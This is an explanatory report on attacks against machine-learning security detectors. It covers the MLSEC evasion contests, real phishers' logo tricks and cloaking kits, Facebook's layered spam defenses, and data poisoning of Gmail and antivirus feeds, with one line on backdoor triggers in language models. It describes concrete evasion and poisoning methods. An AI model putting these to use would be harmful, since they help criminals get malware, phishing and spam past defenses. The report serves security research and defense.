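Nobody got a perfect score in the 2021 malware round. Ceschin and Botacin won both the attack and the defense prizes, and their detector let through the fewest files, 162. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports that attackers evaded the best detectors less than 0.2 percent of the time in almost 90,000 submissions. That rate depends heavily on who was submitting. *All You Need to Know to Win a Cybersecurity Adversarial Machine Learning Competition* (Ceschin and Botacin, 2021) lists ten entrants who made 86,860 queries in total, 55,701 of them by one entrant. The winners succeeded about once in every three queries.

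A Kaspersky team tried a gradient-based attack. It trained a neural network on the EMBER data, calculated which changes to a file's features would lower the network's score, and produced those features by adding bytes or sections to the end of files. A similar method had evaded one of the company's own models. In the team's private tests, the modified files also evaded models with quite different designs. But five of the six contest detectors still flagged them, and the sixth was so weak that almost any change to a file was enough to evade it. The team suspected that the other detectors did not use the features it had changed, or removed the added sections before scoring a file.

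The team then worked out which features mattered most and changed them by hand, making malware look like a particular Windows system file. The altered files scored about 180 points, enough for second place, before anyone checked that they still worked. Many then failed in the contest's sandbox, and the team finished sixth.

Kaspersky's team also tested the detectors on ordinary programs such as Notepad and Paint, which they often flagged as malicious. The winning detector flagged most of the clean files it received. It had passed the organizers' test for false alarms, but the team suspected that the test files came from the same dataset that most entrants had used for training. Part of its resistance to attack may therefore have come from flagging too many clean files, at a rate no vendor could accept.

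### Ten phishing pages

CUJO AI added a phishing round in 2021 for people with little experience of malware. Entrants received ten artificial phishing pages and had to alter the pages' code so that seven detectors scored them below 0.1, where 1 meant certainly phishing. The altered pages had to look exactly the same as the originals, which the organizers checked by comparing screenshots. With ten pages and seven detectors, the maximum score was 70 points.

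The seven detectors were versions of one model. The first used every feature unchanged, and each later version limited more features to a fixed range, so entrants gained less by pushing them to extreme values. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) reports that the organizers' own testers, who knew something about the detectors, needed about 5,000 queries and a few days of intense effort to get a perfect score.

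The contest ran for 42 days, from August 6 to September 17, and four of the nine entrants scored 70. Reeves, who finished third, looked for a harmless page that all seven detectors accepted and found that a large company's home page worked. He encoded the phishing page and put it inside the home page. When someone opened the combined page, the browser rebuilt the phishing page.

The winners were Vladislav Tushkanov and Dmitry Evdokimov of Kaspersky. They first submitted ordinary pages, such as Wikipedia's, and four of the detectors scored even those well above 0.1. From changes in the scores, they guessed that the stricter detectors reacted to the mix of characters in the code and to a large number of formatting tags. They had seen criminals hide phishing pages in unusual encodings, so they tried several. They then scattered an encoded page among Bible verses, which made the mix of characters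 look more natural, and all seven detectors accepted it.

### Queries and working days

Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries it makes. The winners' attack made the fewest, 47 percent fewer than Reeves's and 97 percent fewer than the fourth-place team's.

| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission | People | Person-days at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
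| 1 | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 | 2 | 84 |
| 2 | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 | Not published | Unknown |
| 3 | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 | 1 | 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 | Not published | Unknown |

The last column is calculated as if everyone worked on the problem every day until their final submission. On that basis, the two winners spent 84 person-days over 42 days, seven times as much as Reeves, who spent 12. Apruzzese and colleagues, who had the organizers' submission records, give the ratio as eight. The winners used 288 fewer queries than Reeves but worked 72 more person-days, or a quarter of a person-day for each query saved.

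The assumption is weak, particularly for the winners. Their first submission came on day 31, and if they started then, they spent about 22 person-days. But they wrote that when they entered, the leader already had a perfect score with 343 queries, which nobody had reached until day 41. If so, they did everything in about a day and also spent less effort than Reeves. Apruzzese and colleagues find this hard to believe, because nine of the ten pages were finished seven hours after the 343-query score appeared. The organizers logged submissions but not individual queries, so their records don't show which account is right. Reeves may also have worked only some evenings. Whichever effort figures are right, they can't be worked out from 320 and 608.

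The fourth team made 31 times as many queries as the winners, but its submissions were automated and probably took little human effort. Making many queries did not guarantee a high score, as the entrant in last place made 110,222 and scored three points.

The tie-break rule and the public leaderboard also influenced the counts. After day 12, everyone knew they had to use fewer than 608 queries to win. Kaspersky's team had considered training a copy of the detectors to attack, but dropped the idea because it would have taken too many queries. Apruzzese and colleagues think the two lowest counts would probably not have happened without Reeves's early score. Criminals have no leaderboard to beat, so they have to economize on queries only if the detector's owner limits queries or might notice them.

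### Faces in 2022

In 2022 the organizers stopped counting queries and dropped the malware round. They kept the phishing round but trained some detectors on the page as the browser builds it, which defeated the previous year's encoding trick, according to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022). They also added a task, worth up to 90 points, in which entrants altered photographs of ten celebrities so that a face-recognition model mistook each celebrity for each of the other nine.

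Computed adversarial examples took the top two places in this contest, but only by a tiny fraction of a point. Alexander Meinke won with 89.999912 by pasting parts of one face onto another and then spending hours of computation improving the result with a published search algorithm. The runner-up calculated changes on surrogate models and scored 89.999494. Niklas Bunzel and Lukas Graner came third with 89.998329 by pasting, scaling and blending faces, without any adversarial examples.

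The advantage of computing the changes was clearer in how little they altered the photographs. Adversa AI, the company that ran the face task, reports in *MLSec 2022* (2022) that Jérôme Rony's changes were the smallest. He calculated them on a surrogate model and used only a few hundred queries. The size of the changes didn't count toward the score. It would matter to an attacker who also had to get a photograph past a human, but malware authors rarely need such subtlety, and a working program is much harder to alter than a photograph.

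### What entrants had that criminals lack

Entrants had weeks to work, received a verdict or score for every attempt, and faced no penalty for failure. No vendor studied their files and issued new signatures. These conditions suit computed attacks, which need a lot of feedback. In a survey after the 2021 contest, 38 percent of participants said they came from machine learning, so many of them probably knew the academic methods. That year's contest also offered a bonus prize for attacks that Microsoft's automated testing tool could carry out. If hand-made methods usually won under these conditions, they probably have a larger advantage outside contests. Apruzzese and colleagues found mostly simple tricks of this kind in real phishing pages from July 2022.

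But some features of the contests favored hand-made methods. The tie-break rule penalized long searches in 2020 and 2021, though not in 2019 or 2022. Balazs and Anderson also advised entrants, so the entrants' choices weren't entirely their own. Balazs noted that they had recommended one of the 2020 winners' tricks several times, as well as the runner-up's use of digital signatures.

The detectors were also easier targets than commercial products. The malware detectors used only static analysis, and hiding one program inside another works much less well against a product that also monitors programs as they run. Kaspersky's team pointed out that phishing detectors in real use don't rely on a page's code alone. The contests also drew few successful attackers, five in 2020 for instance, and all were volunteers. The contest results are evidence about which methods work, but not about how often,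 if at all, criminals attack machine-learning detectors.

Later contests have mostly tested defenders. *Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*, by Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues, describes a contest for a 2025 conference on trustworthy machine learning that asked only for detectors. The organizers, who included Battista Biggio, attacked the entries with fixed algorithms. In one track, the algorithm changed up to 100 of an app's features and could query the detector without limit. In another, it altered real apps without knowing how the detector worked. A third track measured how well detectors trained on apps from 2017 to 2019 handled apps from 2020 to 2022. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025), who built the winning detector, report in *DeepTrust* that it caught up to 266 percent more of the altered malware than the runner-up. Because fixed algorithms made the attacks, the contest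 can compare defenses but can't show what a human attacker would do. The Anti-BAD Challenge (2025), for the same conference's 2026 meeting, also asks for defenses, this time against hidden triggers planted in language models.

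## What a phishing detector and Facebook's spam defenses recorded

Apruzzese and colleagues wanted more direct evidence of what criminals do than contests can give, so they studied two defenses that protect real users. One was a security company's phishing detector, and they examined pages it had trouble classifying in July 2022. The other was Facebook's anti-spam system. One co-author, David Freeman, worked for Facebook's parent company, Meta, so the researchers could explain how the system works, but they published no figures on how many attacks it stops or misses.

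### A month of doubtful pages

A phishing page imitates a trusted company's login page, so the security company's detector judged pages by their appearance. It combined several image classifiers for tasks such as recognizing a logo, comparing the page with known brands' pages and finding a form. Together they produced a score for how likely the page was to be phishing. The company blocked or allowed most pages automatically. When the score was inconclusive, human analysts decided, and the company used their verdicts to improve the detector.

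The company hasn't published the design, but researchers have published several detectors of the same general kind. Roh, Jeon and colleagues (2025) describe one, PhishIntention, in *Evaluating Robustness of Reference-based Phishing Detectors*. It finds the logo in a screenshot of the page, then uses one neural network to turn the logo's appearance into a list of numbers and another to do the same for its lettering. It compares the combined list with those for genuine logos. If the logo matches a brand's but the web address belongs to somebody else, the detector has grounds to report phishing.

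The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are in the same proportions and falls as they diverge. Suppose, for simplicity, that each list has only two numbers, the genuine logo gives (3, 4), and the detector accepts a match at 0.9 or more. An exact copy scores 1. If a phisher redraws the company name in different lettering and the list becomes (5, 0), the similarity is (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.6. The match fails, so the detector has no brand to check the address against, although visitors can still read the name.

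The detector analyzed hundreds of thousands of pages that July. Apruzzese and colleagues looked only at imitations of the 40 websites that phishers copied most, and found 9,174 pages that the detector had been uncertain about. Two of the researchers went through the screenshots looking for possible adversarial examples and stopped once they had 100, after about 4,600 pages. Roughly one uncertain page in 46 therefore looked deliberately altered. Most of the others were unlike anything in the training data, for example because a brand had a new logo or, like Netflix, kept changing its background.

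| What the phisher did | Pages out of 100 | Why it confuses the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Restyled the company name | 25 | The lettering no longer matches the genuine logo |
| Blurred the logo | 23 | Letters and shapes lose their edges |
| Cropped part of the logo or name | 20 | Text-reading software gets only a fragment |
| Left out the company name | 16 | No text identifies the brand |
| Left out the logo | 13 | The detector has no image to compare |
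| Used a different logo | 12 | The list of genuine logos doesn't include it |
| Stretched the logo | 11 | The proportions are wrong |

Rarer tricks included putting patterns behind the logo and disguising the words "Log in". The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tricks, and six pages had neither a logo nor a company name. Phishers have used blurring and cropping against text-reading software for decades. None of these changes requires a gradient, and Apruzzese and colleagues thought it reasonable to conclude that attackers would choose them over methods that need more computation.

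The evidence comes from one company in one month, and the way the researchers chose pages favors crude tricks. A page that fooled the detector completely would have received a low score, and the company would have allowed it without an analyst seeing it. Biggio and colleagues' 2013 attack pushed the score as low as possible, so a computed attack that worked well would be the least likely to land among the doubtful pages. An inspection by eye could also have missed changes too small to see. Apruzzese and colleagues conceded in a February 2023 talk that they could not prove how anyone had made a page.

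A larger study had similar findings. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, ran seven published detectors on 451,514 real phishing pages collected between July 2021 and July 2023. The detectors did 20.7 percent worse than on the tidier collections their designers had used. The researchers examined 6,000 failures by hand. Some phishers had removed the logo or the login form, some had changed the logo's colors, and one had written "facebook" in capitals and a different font. In other cases the detector's numbers for a fake logo or page resembled those for a legitimate one. A computed attack would be designed to produce this result, but it can also happen by chance. Some failures came from outdated logo lists rather than evasion, because brands had redesigned their logos.

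### Do altered pages still fool people?

Getting past a detector doesn't help a phisher if the victim then notices something wrong. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, showed people 18 pages that had got past one component of a real detector, without telling them that the study was about phishing. They included no ordinary phishing pages for comparison, so the study can't show whether the alterations made people less likely to be fooled.

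Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, made that comparison with 470 people in the United States. Each person judged 15 screenshots, seven of which showed genuine pages. For half the participants, the other eight were ordinary phishing pages. The other half saw four phishing pages that the researchers had altered to evade their own detector, and four real phishing pages from the July 2022 collection.

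| Phishing pages | Share of answers that recognized them |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| Altered by the researchers: extra images at the bottom, a visible password or a new background | 50–56% |
| Altered by the researchers: typing errors | 85% |
| Real evasive pages from July 2022 | 63% |

Participants noticed text errors far more readily than changes to pictures. The researchers analyzed 89 answers about pages with a new background, and only three mentioned the background. Participants did slightly worse on brands whose websites they visited often, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

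An ordinary phishing page fooled 49 of every 100 viewers and a real evasive page fooled 37, so the evasive page needs roughly 1.3 times as many visitors to catch the same number of victims. A page with typing errors fooled only 15 and needs roughly 3.3 times as many. Since a blocked page gets hardly any visitors, a blurred logo is probably worthwhile for the phisher, but typing errors may not be.

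The 12-point gap between ordinary and real evasive pages is statistically significant, but the alterations may not have caused all of it. The ordinary pages came from a collection released in 2018 and the evasive ones from 2022, so they may also have differed in how well they were made. Participants were probably more alert than usual because the researchers had told them to look for phishing, but the screenshots didn't show web addresses, which might have given some pages away.

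### Hiding the page from the detector

Computed attacks on phishing detectors still work in the laboratory. The designers of PhishIntention and its successor DynaPhish had reported that such attacks almost never succeeded. The detectors round off values inside their networks, which makes the gradient hard to calculate, but Roh and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows about the rounding can get around it. Their attacks fooled individual components 84.1 to 95.6 percent of the time. Attacks on whole detectors cut the share of phishing pages caught to between 3 and 33 percent. Most of these attacks relied on knowledge of the models' internals, but one only covered up the logo.

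Roh and colleagues also found that slightly blurring each screenshot before analysis weakened the computed attacks without making the detector worse on unaltered pages. This kind of defense works because small computed changes are easily disrupted, but it can't restore a logo that the phisher has covered or removed.

Phishers may be able to evade detectors that use other features by making changes that need no computing. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, studied four kinds of model on a standard collection of 11,055 websites, each described by 30 features that can be suspicious, neutral or legitimate. They gave each change an effort score, with one unit for a change a phisher can make within a day and four for one that takes weeks, such as building up a website's traffic. They then searched for the set of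 changes with the lowest total score that would get each detected phishing site past the model.

The median cost of evasion was two units for all four models, from a simple linear one to large sets of decision trees. Getting a free security certificate, for example, costs two units because it changes one low-cost feature from suspicious to legitimate. Three low-cost features accounted for 82 to 96 percent of changes, depending on the model. Allagan and colleagues help explain this by proving that if at least half of the detected sites can evade a model through a single change at the lowest cost, the median can't be higher than that cost. To raise the median, a defender has to remove the low-cost features or make them harder to fake. The researchers estimated the costs themselves and altered lists of features instead of real websites.

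Real phishers often avoid the model altogether by hiding their pages from unwanted visitors, which is called cloaking. Many of them use a phishing kit, a ready-made package of fake pages and the code to run them. Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild*, examined 1,300 kits from 2020 to 2023. Of these, 600 checked each visitor's internet address against a list of addresses belonging to search engines, security companies, universities and others, and showed an error page to anyone on the list. To do the same job, 312 kits looked up the visitor's internet provider and blocked certain names, in one case any that contained the word "University". A detector that receives an error page has no phishing page to score, so the phisher doesn't need to know anything about its model.

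Even these simple methods were often copied or missing. The block lists in 126 kits were practically identical, and 284 kits, or 22 percent, had no means of evasion. Ousat and colleagues acknowledge that their collection may lack more sophisticated kits that escaped detection.

Because of cloaking, a detector's accuracy on stored screenshots is a poor guide to how well it protects people. *TraceScope* (2026) describes a two-week pilot at one organization in which 18 of 71 live links blocked ordinary automated browsers. Among the pages those browsers could load, every one that PhishIntention reported as phishing was phishing. With the blocked pages included, only 45 percent of its reports were correct, which the paper attributes to partly loaded pages. The sample is small, but Japanese data also show the problem. *PhishLumos* (2025) analyzed links that Japan's national incident response team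 had confirmed as phishing but whose content automated tools had failed to retrieve. It found cloaking or deceptive redirection in 38.8 percent of these cases. Another 37.6 percent were inaccessible or blocked the scanner, though some of those sites may have been offline.

Emails that get through show similar tricks. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025), in *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, collected messages that had passed every security layer at five companies over ten months and that employees then reported. To load the linked pages, the researchers had to build a browser that could get past services that block automated visitors. Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics*, found text inside images in 47 percent of 386 phishing emails, the method spammers had adopted around 2005. The spam filter in the study tended to score these emails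 as less suspicious, but it tended to score emails with invalid page code, another common feature, as more suspicious.

### Altered pictures on Chinese forums

The best search for computed adversarial examples among real attacks looked at pornographic advertising. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019; a different team from the one behind the user studies) collected about 4.04 million images posted in 2018 on the Chinese forum site Baidu Tieba and the Chinese microblogging service Sina Weibo. Both sites ban explicit images and regularly remove them, so advertisers of pornographic apps and videos alter their pictures to get past automatic checks while leaving enough visible to attract customers.

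Because the altered advertisements had to stay attractive, the researchers had a way to find them. Their program kept images that contained text or a QR code, since an advertisement has to tell people where to go. It then located each person in the picture and checked that region separately, to reduce the effect of noise or stickers elsewhere. Finally, it ran four existing detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and reported only pictures that at least one of them missed. In a test on 500 images, 91 percent of the program's reports were correct, and it found 85 percent of the altered advertisements.

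The program found 4,353 such pictures, about one in 930, and 35.6 percent of them got past all four detectors. Advertisers had added noise to 49 percent, covered part of the picture in 35 percent, rotated 25 percent and blurred 19 percent. When the researchers applied some of these changes to ordinary pornographic pictures, rotating them by 45 degrees hid them from the detectors much better than rotating by 90. Of the color changes they tried, a green tint made pictures hardest to detect and a red tint easiest, probably because the detectors look for skin color.

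Yuan and colleagues then looked for pictures that got past every detector with almost invisible changes, like those in the academic papers, and found none. To check that their program could have found such pictures, they computed 200 adversarial examples against Yahoo's model. Yahoo's model missed all 200, but their program caught 196. They concluded that the advertisers probably relied on a fixed set of tricks, not on gradients.

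However, the check covers only subtle attacks. Advertisers didn't need to hide their alterations, and a picture with heavy, visible computed noise would have looked much like the other noisy ones. The largest campaign does suggest low-effort mass production, since 1,238 of its 1,325 pictures were variants of one image. The results also may not apply elsewhere, since the researchers found only six altered advertisements among 80,000 images on Twitter, where advertisers had less reason to disguise them.

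Baidu's image detector recognized 35.5 percent of the advertisers' altered pictures, but by the end of August 2018 Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that posted them, or 89 percent. Weibo had removed only 73 of 472. The study doesn't explain why Baidu closed the accounts, and user complaints may have led to many of the closures. A platform evidently has ways to stop an advertiser besides recognizing the picture.

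### Facebook's four layers

Facebook builds its spam defenses on the same idea. Suppose a spammer wants to post a pornographic picture with a link. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers, all of which the spammer has to get past:

1. Automation: is a program doing this? This layer covers visitors who haven't logged in as well as those who have, and it stops anyone who sends many requests in a short time.
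2. Access: did the person get permission to post honestly? Posting requires an account, and spammers use fake accounts, hijacked ones or stolen access tokens, which let a program act for a user.
3. Activity: does the account behave like an ordinary user's? Facebook looks at how fast it acts, what mix of actions it takes and how it deals with other users.
4. Application: is the content itself forbidden? Here deep learning models look for such things as nudity and hate speech.

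Academic attacks usually target the fourth layer. If the first three work well, most of what reaches it comes from real users who break the rules on a small scale. Professional spammers tend to fail at an earlier layer because each post earns very little, so they have to post a lot, usually with automation.

When a post looks suspicious, a separate component decides whether to ban the user, remove the content, require a test that is hard for programs to pass, or wait. The layers share information, so a possibly fake account may be limited to posting more slowly. The same picture can therefore get different responses at different times, for reasons the spammer can't see or control.

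These obstacles would disrupt a search like the one Xu and colleagues ran against PDF detectors, which tested 48 altered copies per round for up to 20 rounds, or 960 submissions. If Facebook suspended each account after 20 suspicious posts, a hypothetical figure, the search would use up 48 accounts. If each verdict took a day, the search would last 20 days, because each round depends on the results of the one before. Some results would also be misleading. If Facebook removed a post because the account was posting too fast, the search program would record the picture as a failure and keep altering it, even though the picture itself might have passed.

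A spammer could avoid most of these queries by training a surrogate model and using it to compute the changes privately. But it would be hard to check whether the surrogate resembled Facebook's model, and the spammer would still need to post the picture from an account that behaved normally. A spammer who had solved those problems could also try a few hand-made alterations.

Apruzzese and colleagues concede that a spammer who posts rarely and imitates an ordinary user carefully is harder to catch. They expect few spammers to do this, because most people who see an advertisement for fake sunglasses don't buy them, so a spammer has to reach many people to make sales. But an attacker who needs to reach only one particular person could put much more effort into each post.

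## Poisoned training data: spam filters and shared malware feeds

Unlike evasion, poisoning changes what a detector learns. The organizations in Microsoft's 2020 survey worried about poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning. Security companies are particularly exposed because much of their training data comes from strangers. Email providers train their filters on messages that users mark as spam or not spam. Antivirus companies share suspicious files, often through VirusTotal, and use one another's verdicts to help label them. An attacker can therefore add examples to the training data without breaking into any system.

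### How false reports change a weight

A hypothetical spam filter divides the share of spam messages containing a word by the share of good messages containing it, and uses the natural logarithm of the result as the word's weight. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total is 2.0 or more.

The training data holds 10,000 spam messages and 10,000 good ones. The word "refund" appears in 400 of the spam messages and 100 of the good ones, so its weight is ln(4% / 1%) = 1.39. A spam message that contains "refund" and gets 1.2 from its other words scores 2.59, so the filter blocks it. The spammers then send 300 messages containing "refund" to their own ten accounts, mark them all as "not spam" and wait for the filter to retrain. The last row of the table shows the result if the filter counts at most five reports from each account.

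| False reports counted | Spam with "refund" | "Good" messages with "refund" | Weight | Score of the spam message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 of 10,000 | 100 of 10,000 | 1.39 | 2.59, blocked |
| 300 | 400 of 10,000 | 400 of 10,300 | 0.03 | 1.23, delivered |
| 50 | 400 of 10,000 | 150 of 10,050 | 0.99 | 2.19, blocked |

The 300 false reports make up 1.5 percent of the training data, but they remove nearly all of the word's weight because few good messages contained it before. An attacker would need 30,000 false reports to have the same effect on a filter trained on 100 times as much data.

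False reports can also make a filter block harmless messages. If someone reports 300 genuine messages containing "refund" as spam, the word's weight rises to 1.92. A shop's email that contains "refund" and whose other words add 0.3 then scores 2.22 instead of 1.69, so the filter blocks it.

In research papers, the attacker usually calculates which examples to add instead of sending them in bulk. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes such an attack on a simple learned malware detector. The attack solves an optimization problem to find training examples that would make the detector miss one type of malware while still catching others. It also makes the examples resemble harmless data to make them harder for a defender to spot.

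### Four attempts on Gmail

The best-known report of criminals poisoning a security model comes from Google. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

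Bursztein did not name the groups, give the number of reports, or say that any extra spam reached users. He described bulk false reporting, as in the invented example, with no sign that the spammers had calculated which messages to report. Even so, these were real criminals trying to corrupt a model in daily use. Their attempts fit McAfee's prediction, published the same November, that attackers would try to disrupt defenders' models. But Bursztein described the practice as regular and gave no earlier figures, so we can't tell from his account whether it was growing.

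He recommended that companies limit how much of the training data any one user or internet address can supply. He also recommended running each new model beside the old one on the same traffic to see how much the results change, and releasing it only if it correctly classifies a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages. Gmail also combined several learned filters with a reputation system, so skewing one model would not necessarily get a message delivered.

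### Harmless files that antivirus products blocked

Antivirus companies had run into the same problem years earlier through the files they shared. Magnus Kalkuhl (2010), an analyst at Kaspersky, recounted how a German computer magazine made a harmless file, asked Kaspersky to flag it falsely and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 products flagged it. Kaspersky then ran its own test with 20 harmless files, falsely flagging ten. According to ESET's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), Kaspersky reported that up to 14 other vendors had copied its detections within ten days, though several flagged only one or two files. ESET is a rival of Kaspersky and was not among the vendors reported to have copied it.

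The clearest harm came in March 2013, when Microsoft's antivirus software wrongly flagged a Brother printer installer, an Epson program and a file utility (Jia and Batchelder, 2013, *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*). The mistake affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft corrected it within eight hours. The day before, someone had sent in hundreds of harmless files containing fragments of the patterns that Microsoft and other vendors used to recognize malware. Microsoft's automated system mistook the files for disguised malware and wrote new signatures that also matched legitimate software.

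In the slides for their talk *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, Batchelder and Jia (2013) counted about 300 of these altered files in March and April and about 2,000 more from late April on. The later files were junk, apparently meant to probe weaknesses in the signatures, and nearly caused another false alarm. Two of the altered files ended up in the August test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that rates antivirus products. Microsoft responded by adding a check for altered clean files, using narrower signatures and no longer counting other vendors' detections when judging a file.

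These files were closer to the attacks in research papers than the false reports to Gmail were, because the attacker had studied how the vendors' systems reacted and designed the files around those reactions. But the system that failed was a program that wrote signatures automatically, not a trained model, and the attacker did not need to compute a gradient.

Eugene Kaspersky (2015) described similar trouble at his company in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*. He wrote that its products had wrongly flagged the Steam gaming program, Mail.ru's game center and the QQ messaging program in November 2012. Over several months, the company had received several dozen copies of these programs with malicious code added and had stored them as malware. When the real developers released updates, the products flagged the new versions because they closely resembled the stored copies. These errors came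 from comparing new files with corrupted examples, which is closer to how a learned detector fails, although Kaspersky did not say whether a trained model was involved.

### The accusation against Kaspersky

In August 2015, Reuters published *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* (Menn, 2015), in which two former Kaspersky employees accused the company itself. They said it had secretly doctored common software and sent it anonymously to VirusTotal, so that Microsoft, AVG, Avast and others would flag the genuine versions. They also said Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish rivals he thought were copying his product. In the full report, published by iTnews as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, they said the attacks peaked between 2009 and 2013 and described weeks or months of work to take rivals' software apart.

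Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusation "meritless and simply false". Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the printer incident, and the former employees declined to describe any specific attack in detail. Two weeks later Reuters quoted emails attributed to Eugene Kaspersky. One from July 2009, printed in the Lincoln Daily News, described a growing desire to "smack them with their falses", meaning AVG. Kaspersky Lab answered that the emails "may not be legitimate". If the email is real, it is evidence of his motive, but it does not show that anyone carried out the plan.

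Ondrej Vlcek, Avast's chief operating officer, had suspected that the attacks came from well-equipped malware writers who wanted some fun. Boris Sharov, who ran Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main Russian competitor, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that it wasn't clear to him that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked anyone. Dr.Web had run its own test, sending two slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and explaining that they were harmless. Seven products flagged them anyway, and a week later half the products did. Vendors discussed the attacks at a closed meeting in 2013 and considered whether a rival company or a powerful malware author was responsible, but reached no conclusion.

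The harm to Microsoft's customers is well documented, but the culprit is unknown. AVG's former technology chief said that bad samples arrived in waves, about four times a year for four years, until early 2013. They stopped after AVG set up filters and improved its detection engine.

### Altered ransomware on VirusTotal

MITRE ATLAS lists a 2020 incident in which an unknown person uploaded copies of a ransomware program, made with a publicly available tool that rewrites a program's instructions. Researchers at McAfee discovered the copies after noticing an unusual rise in reports of that ransomware family. The text inside the files was equivalent, and their code was 74 to 98 percent similar. Several vendors began to classify the files as that ransomware, although most of the copies wouldn't run.

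MITRE concluded that the ransomware copies had "poisoned the dataset" that models use to recognize the family. Its entry cites no outside report and gives no evidence that any detector became less accurate. The labels weren't plainly false, since every copy came from the ransomware. A model might have learned misleading details from so many broken copies, but the uploader might just as well have been testing which versions antivirus products would miss. The uploads look more like bulk submission than an attack planned against a model.

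### Can an outsider get into the data?

Raff and colleagues rated poisoning "unrealistic" for attackers with little or partial knowledge of a model and "impractical" for those who know everything about it. In experiments they cited, poisoning often failed even under conditions that favored the attacker. They also argued that an attacker who has to change a lot of data could use the effort better elsewhere. A company can return to data it collected before an attack, and it can attach a cryptographic signature to each example and its label so that any later change is obvious.

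This argument works well for a company that collects and labels its own data. A signature proves that nobody has altered an example since the company signed it, but it can't prove that the label was correct. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could corrupt data at the source, but they think this is much harder, perhaps requiring a job as a labeler. Corrupting the data that Gmail or an antivirus vendor collects is much easier, because anyone can report a message or upload a file.

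Their eight cases include no poisoning partly because of how they chose them. The ATLAS catalogue doesn't include the Gmail or Microsoft incidents, and the VirusTotal uploads don't meet their requirement for a detailed outside reference. None of the 42 case studies added to the catalogue since March 2025 describes the poisoning of a security detector, but a vendor could have suffered such an attack without MITRE hearing of it.

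The incidents mostly support Raff and colleagues' view of harm. Google reported attempts but no damage, and the antivirus vendors used filters and better checks on shared files to reduce their problem. None of these companies reported needing a model trained to resist adversarial examples.

### How few files are enough

Laboratory results suggest that a poisoner may not need much data. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* describes an experiment by Battista Biggio and colleagues on Malheur, a program that sorts malware into groups. A 5 percent addition of carefully chosen samples made the program merge 40 groups into one.

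*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits a difference between traditional antivirus programs, which may base a verdict on a few bytes, and learned detectors, which use much more of a file. An attacker can change a file slightly so that antivirus programs label it wrongly while the learned detector's input stays almost the same. A detector trained on such files learns the wrong answer for the original. The attacker needs to know only what verdicts the antivirus programs give, and nothing about the detector.

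The researchers used 13 antivirus programs to label the data and trained eight detectors on it. They chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless files as targets. For each target, poisoned files amounting to 0.06 percent of the training data were enough to make the detectors misclassify 92 percent of the targets on average. Accuracy on other files barely changed, so a routine test would probably miss the attack. Against the best of six defenses, the attack still worked 82 percent of the time.

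Even 0.06 percent of a million-file training set is 600 files for each target, or 60,000 for a hundred targets. The attack also depends on the vendor collecting those files and trusting their labels, which the experiment assumed. Yang and colleagues did submit altered files to VirusTotal. The harmless files drew enough malicious verdicts to pass the thresholds that researchers commonly use to label a file as malware. The malicious files drew substantially fewer such verdicts than before, which Yang and colleagues call only a "potential" risk.

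An attacker who wants to spread malware has little reason to poison training data. If antivirus programs already label an altered piece of malware harmless, the attacker can send it straight to victims, unless a learned detector also blocks it, in which case the attacker has to wait for the vendor to retrain the detector. Poisoning is more useful to someone who wants a rival's harmless program blocked, because the rival's customers run the original file and sending out an altered one wouldn't affect them. The documented harm to antivirus customers in 2012 and 2013 was of this second kind.

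## What criminals did instead: packing, disabling security software and stolen logins

Criminals who spread malware for money want to encrypt a company's files or steal its data. Computing an attack on a detector's model is one of several ways to do that, and it is worth doing only if it takes less time and money than every other method that still works.

If an attempt costs *C*, counting working time and the risk of discovery as money, and works with probability *q*, each success costs *C*/*q* on average. With invented figures, a $100 method that works one time in five costs $500 per success, which is less than a $1,000 method that works every time. To push criminals into computing adversarial examples, defenders would therefore have to make every simple method more expensive per success than the computed one. Making one simple method less reliable is not enough by itself.

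### Packing

Packing means compressing or encrypting a program and adding a small piece of code that restores it in memory when the program runs. Packing evades signatures and static models because they examine mainly the outer layer. It doesn't hide what the program does while running, so a sandbox can still catch the program. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software can too, because it monitors behavior on a computer and can block it.

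A detector can't flag every packed file as malicious, because legitimate companies also pack their programs to protect their code and prevent unlicensed use. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) examined programs that a security company had analyzed for its customers over about three years. At least 75 percent of the malicious programs were packed, and so were up to half of the harmless ones.

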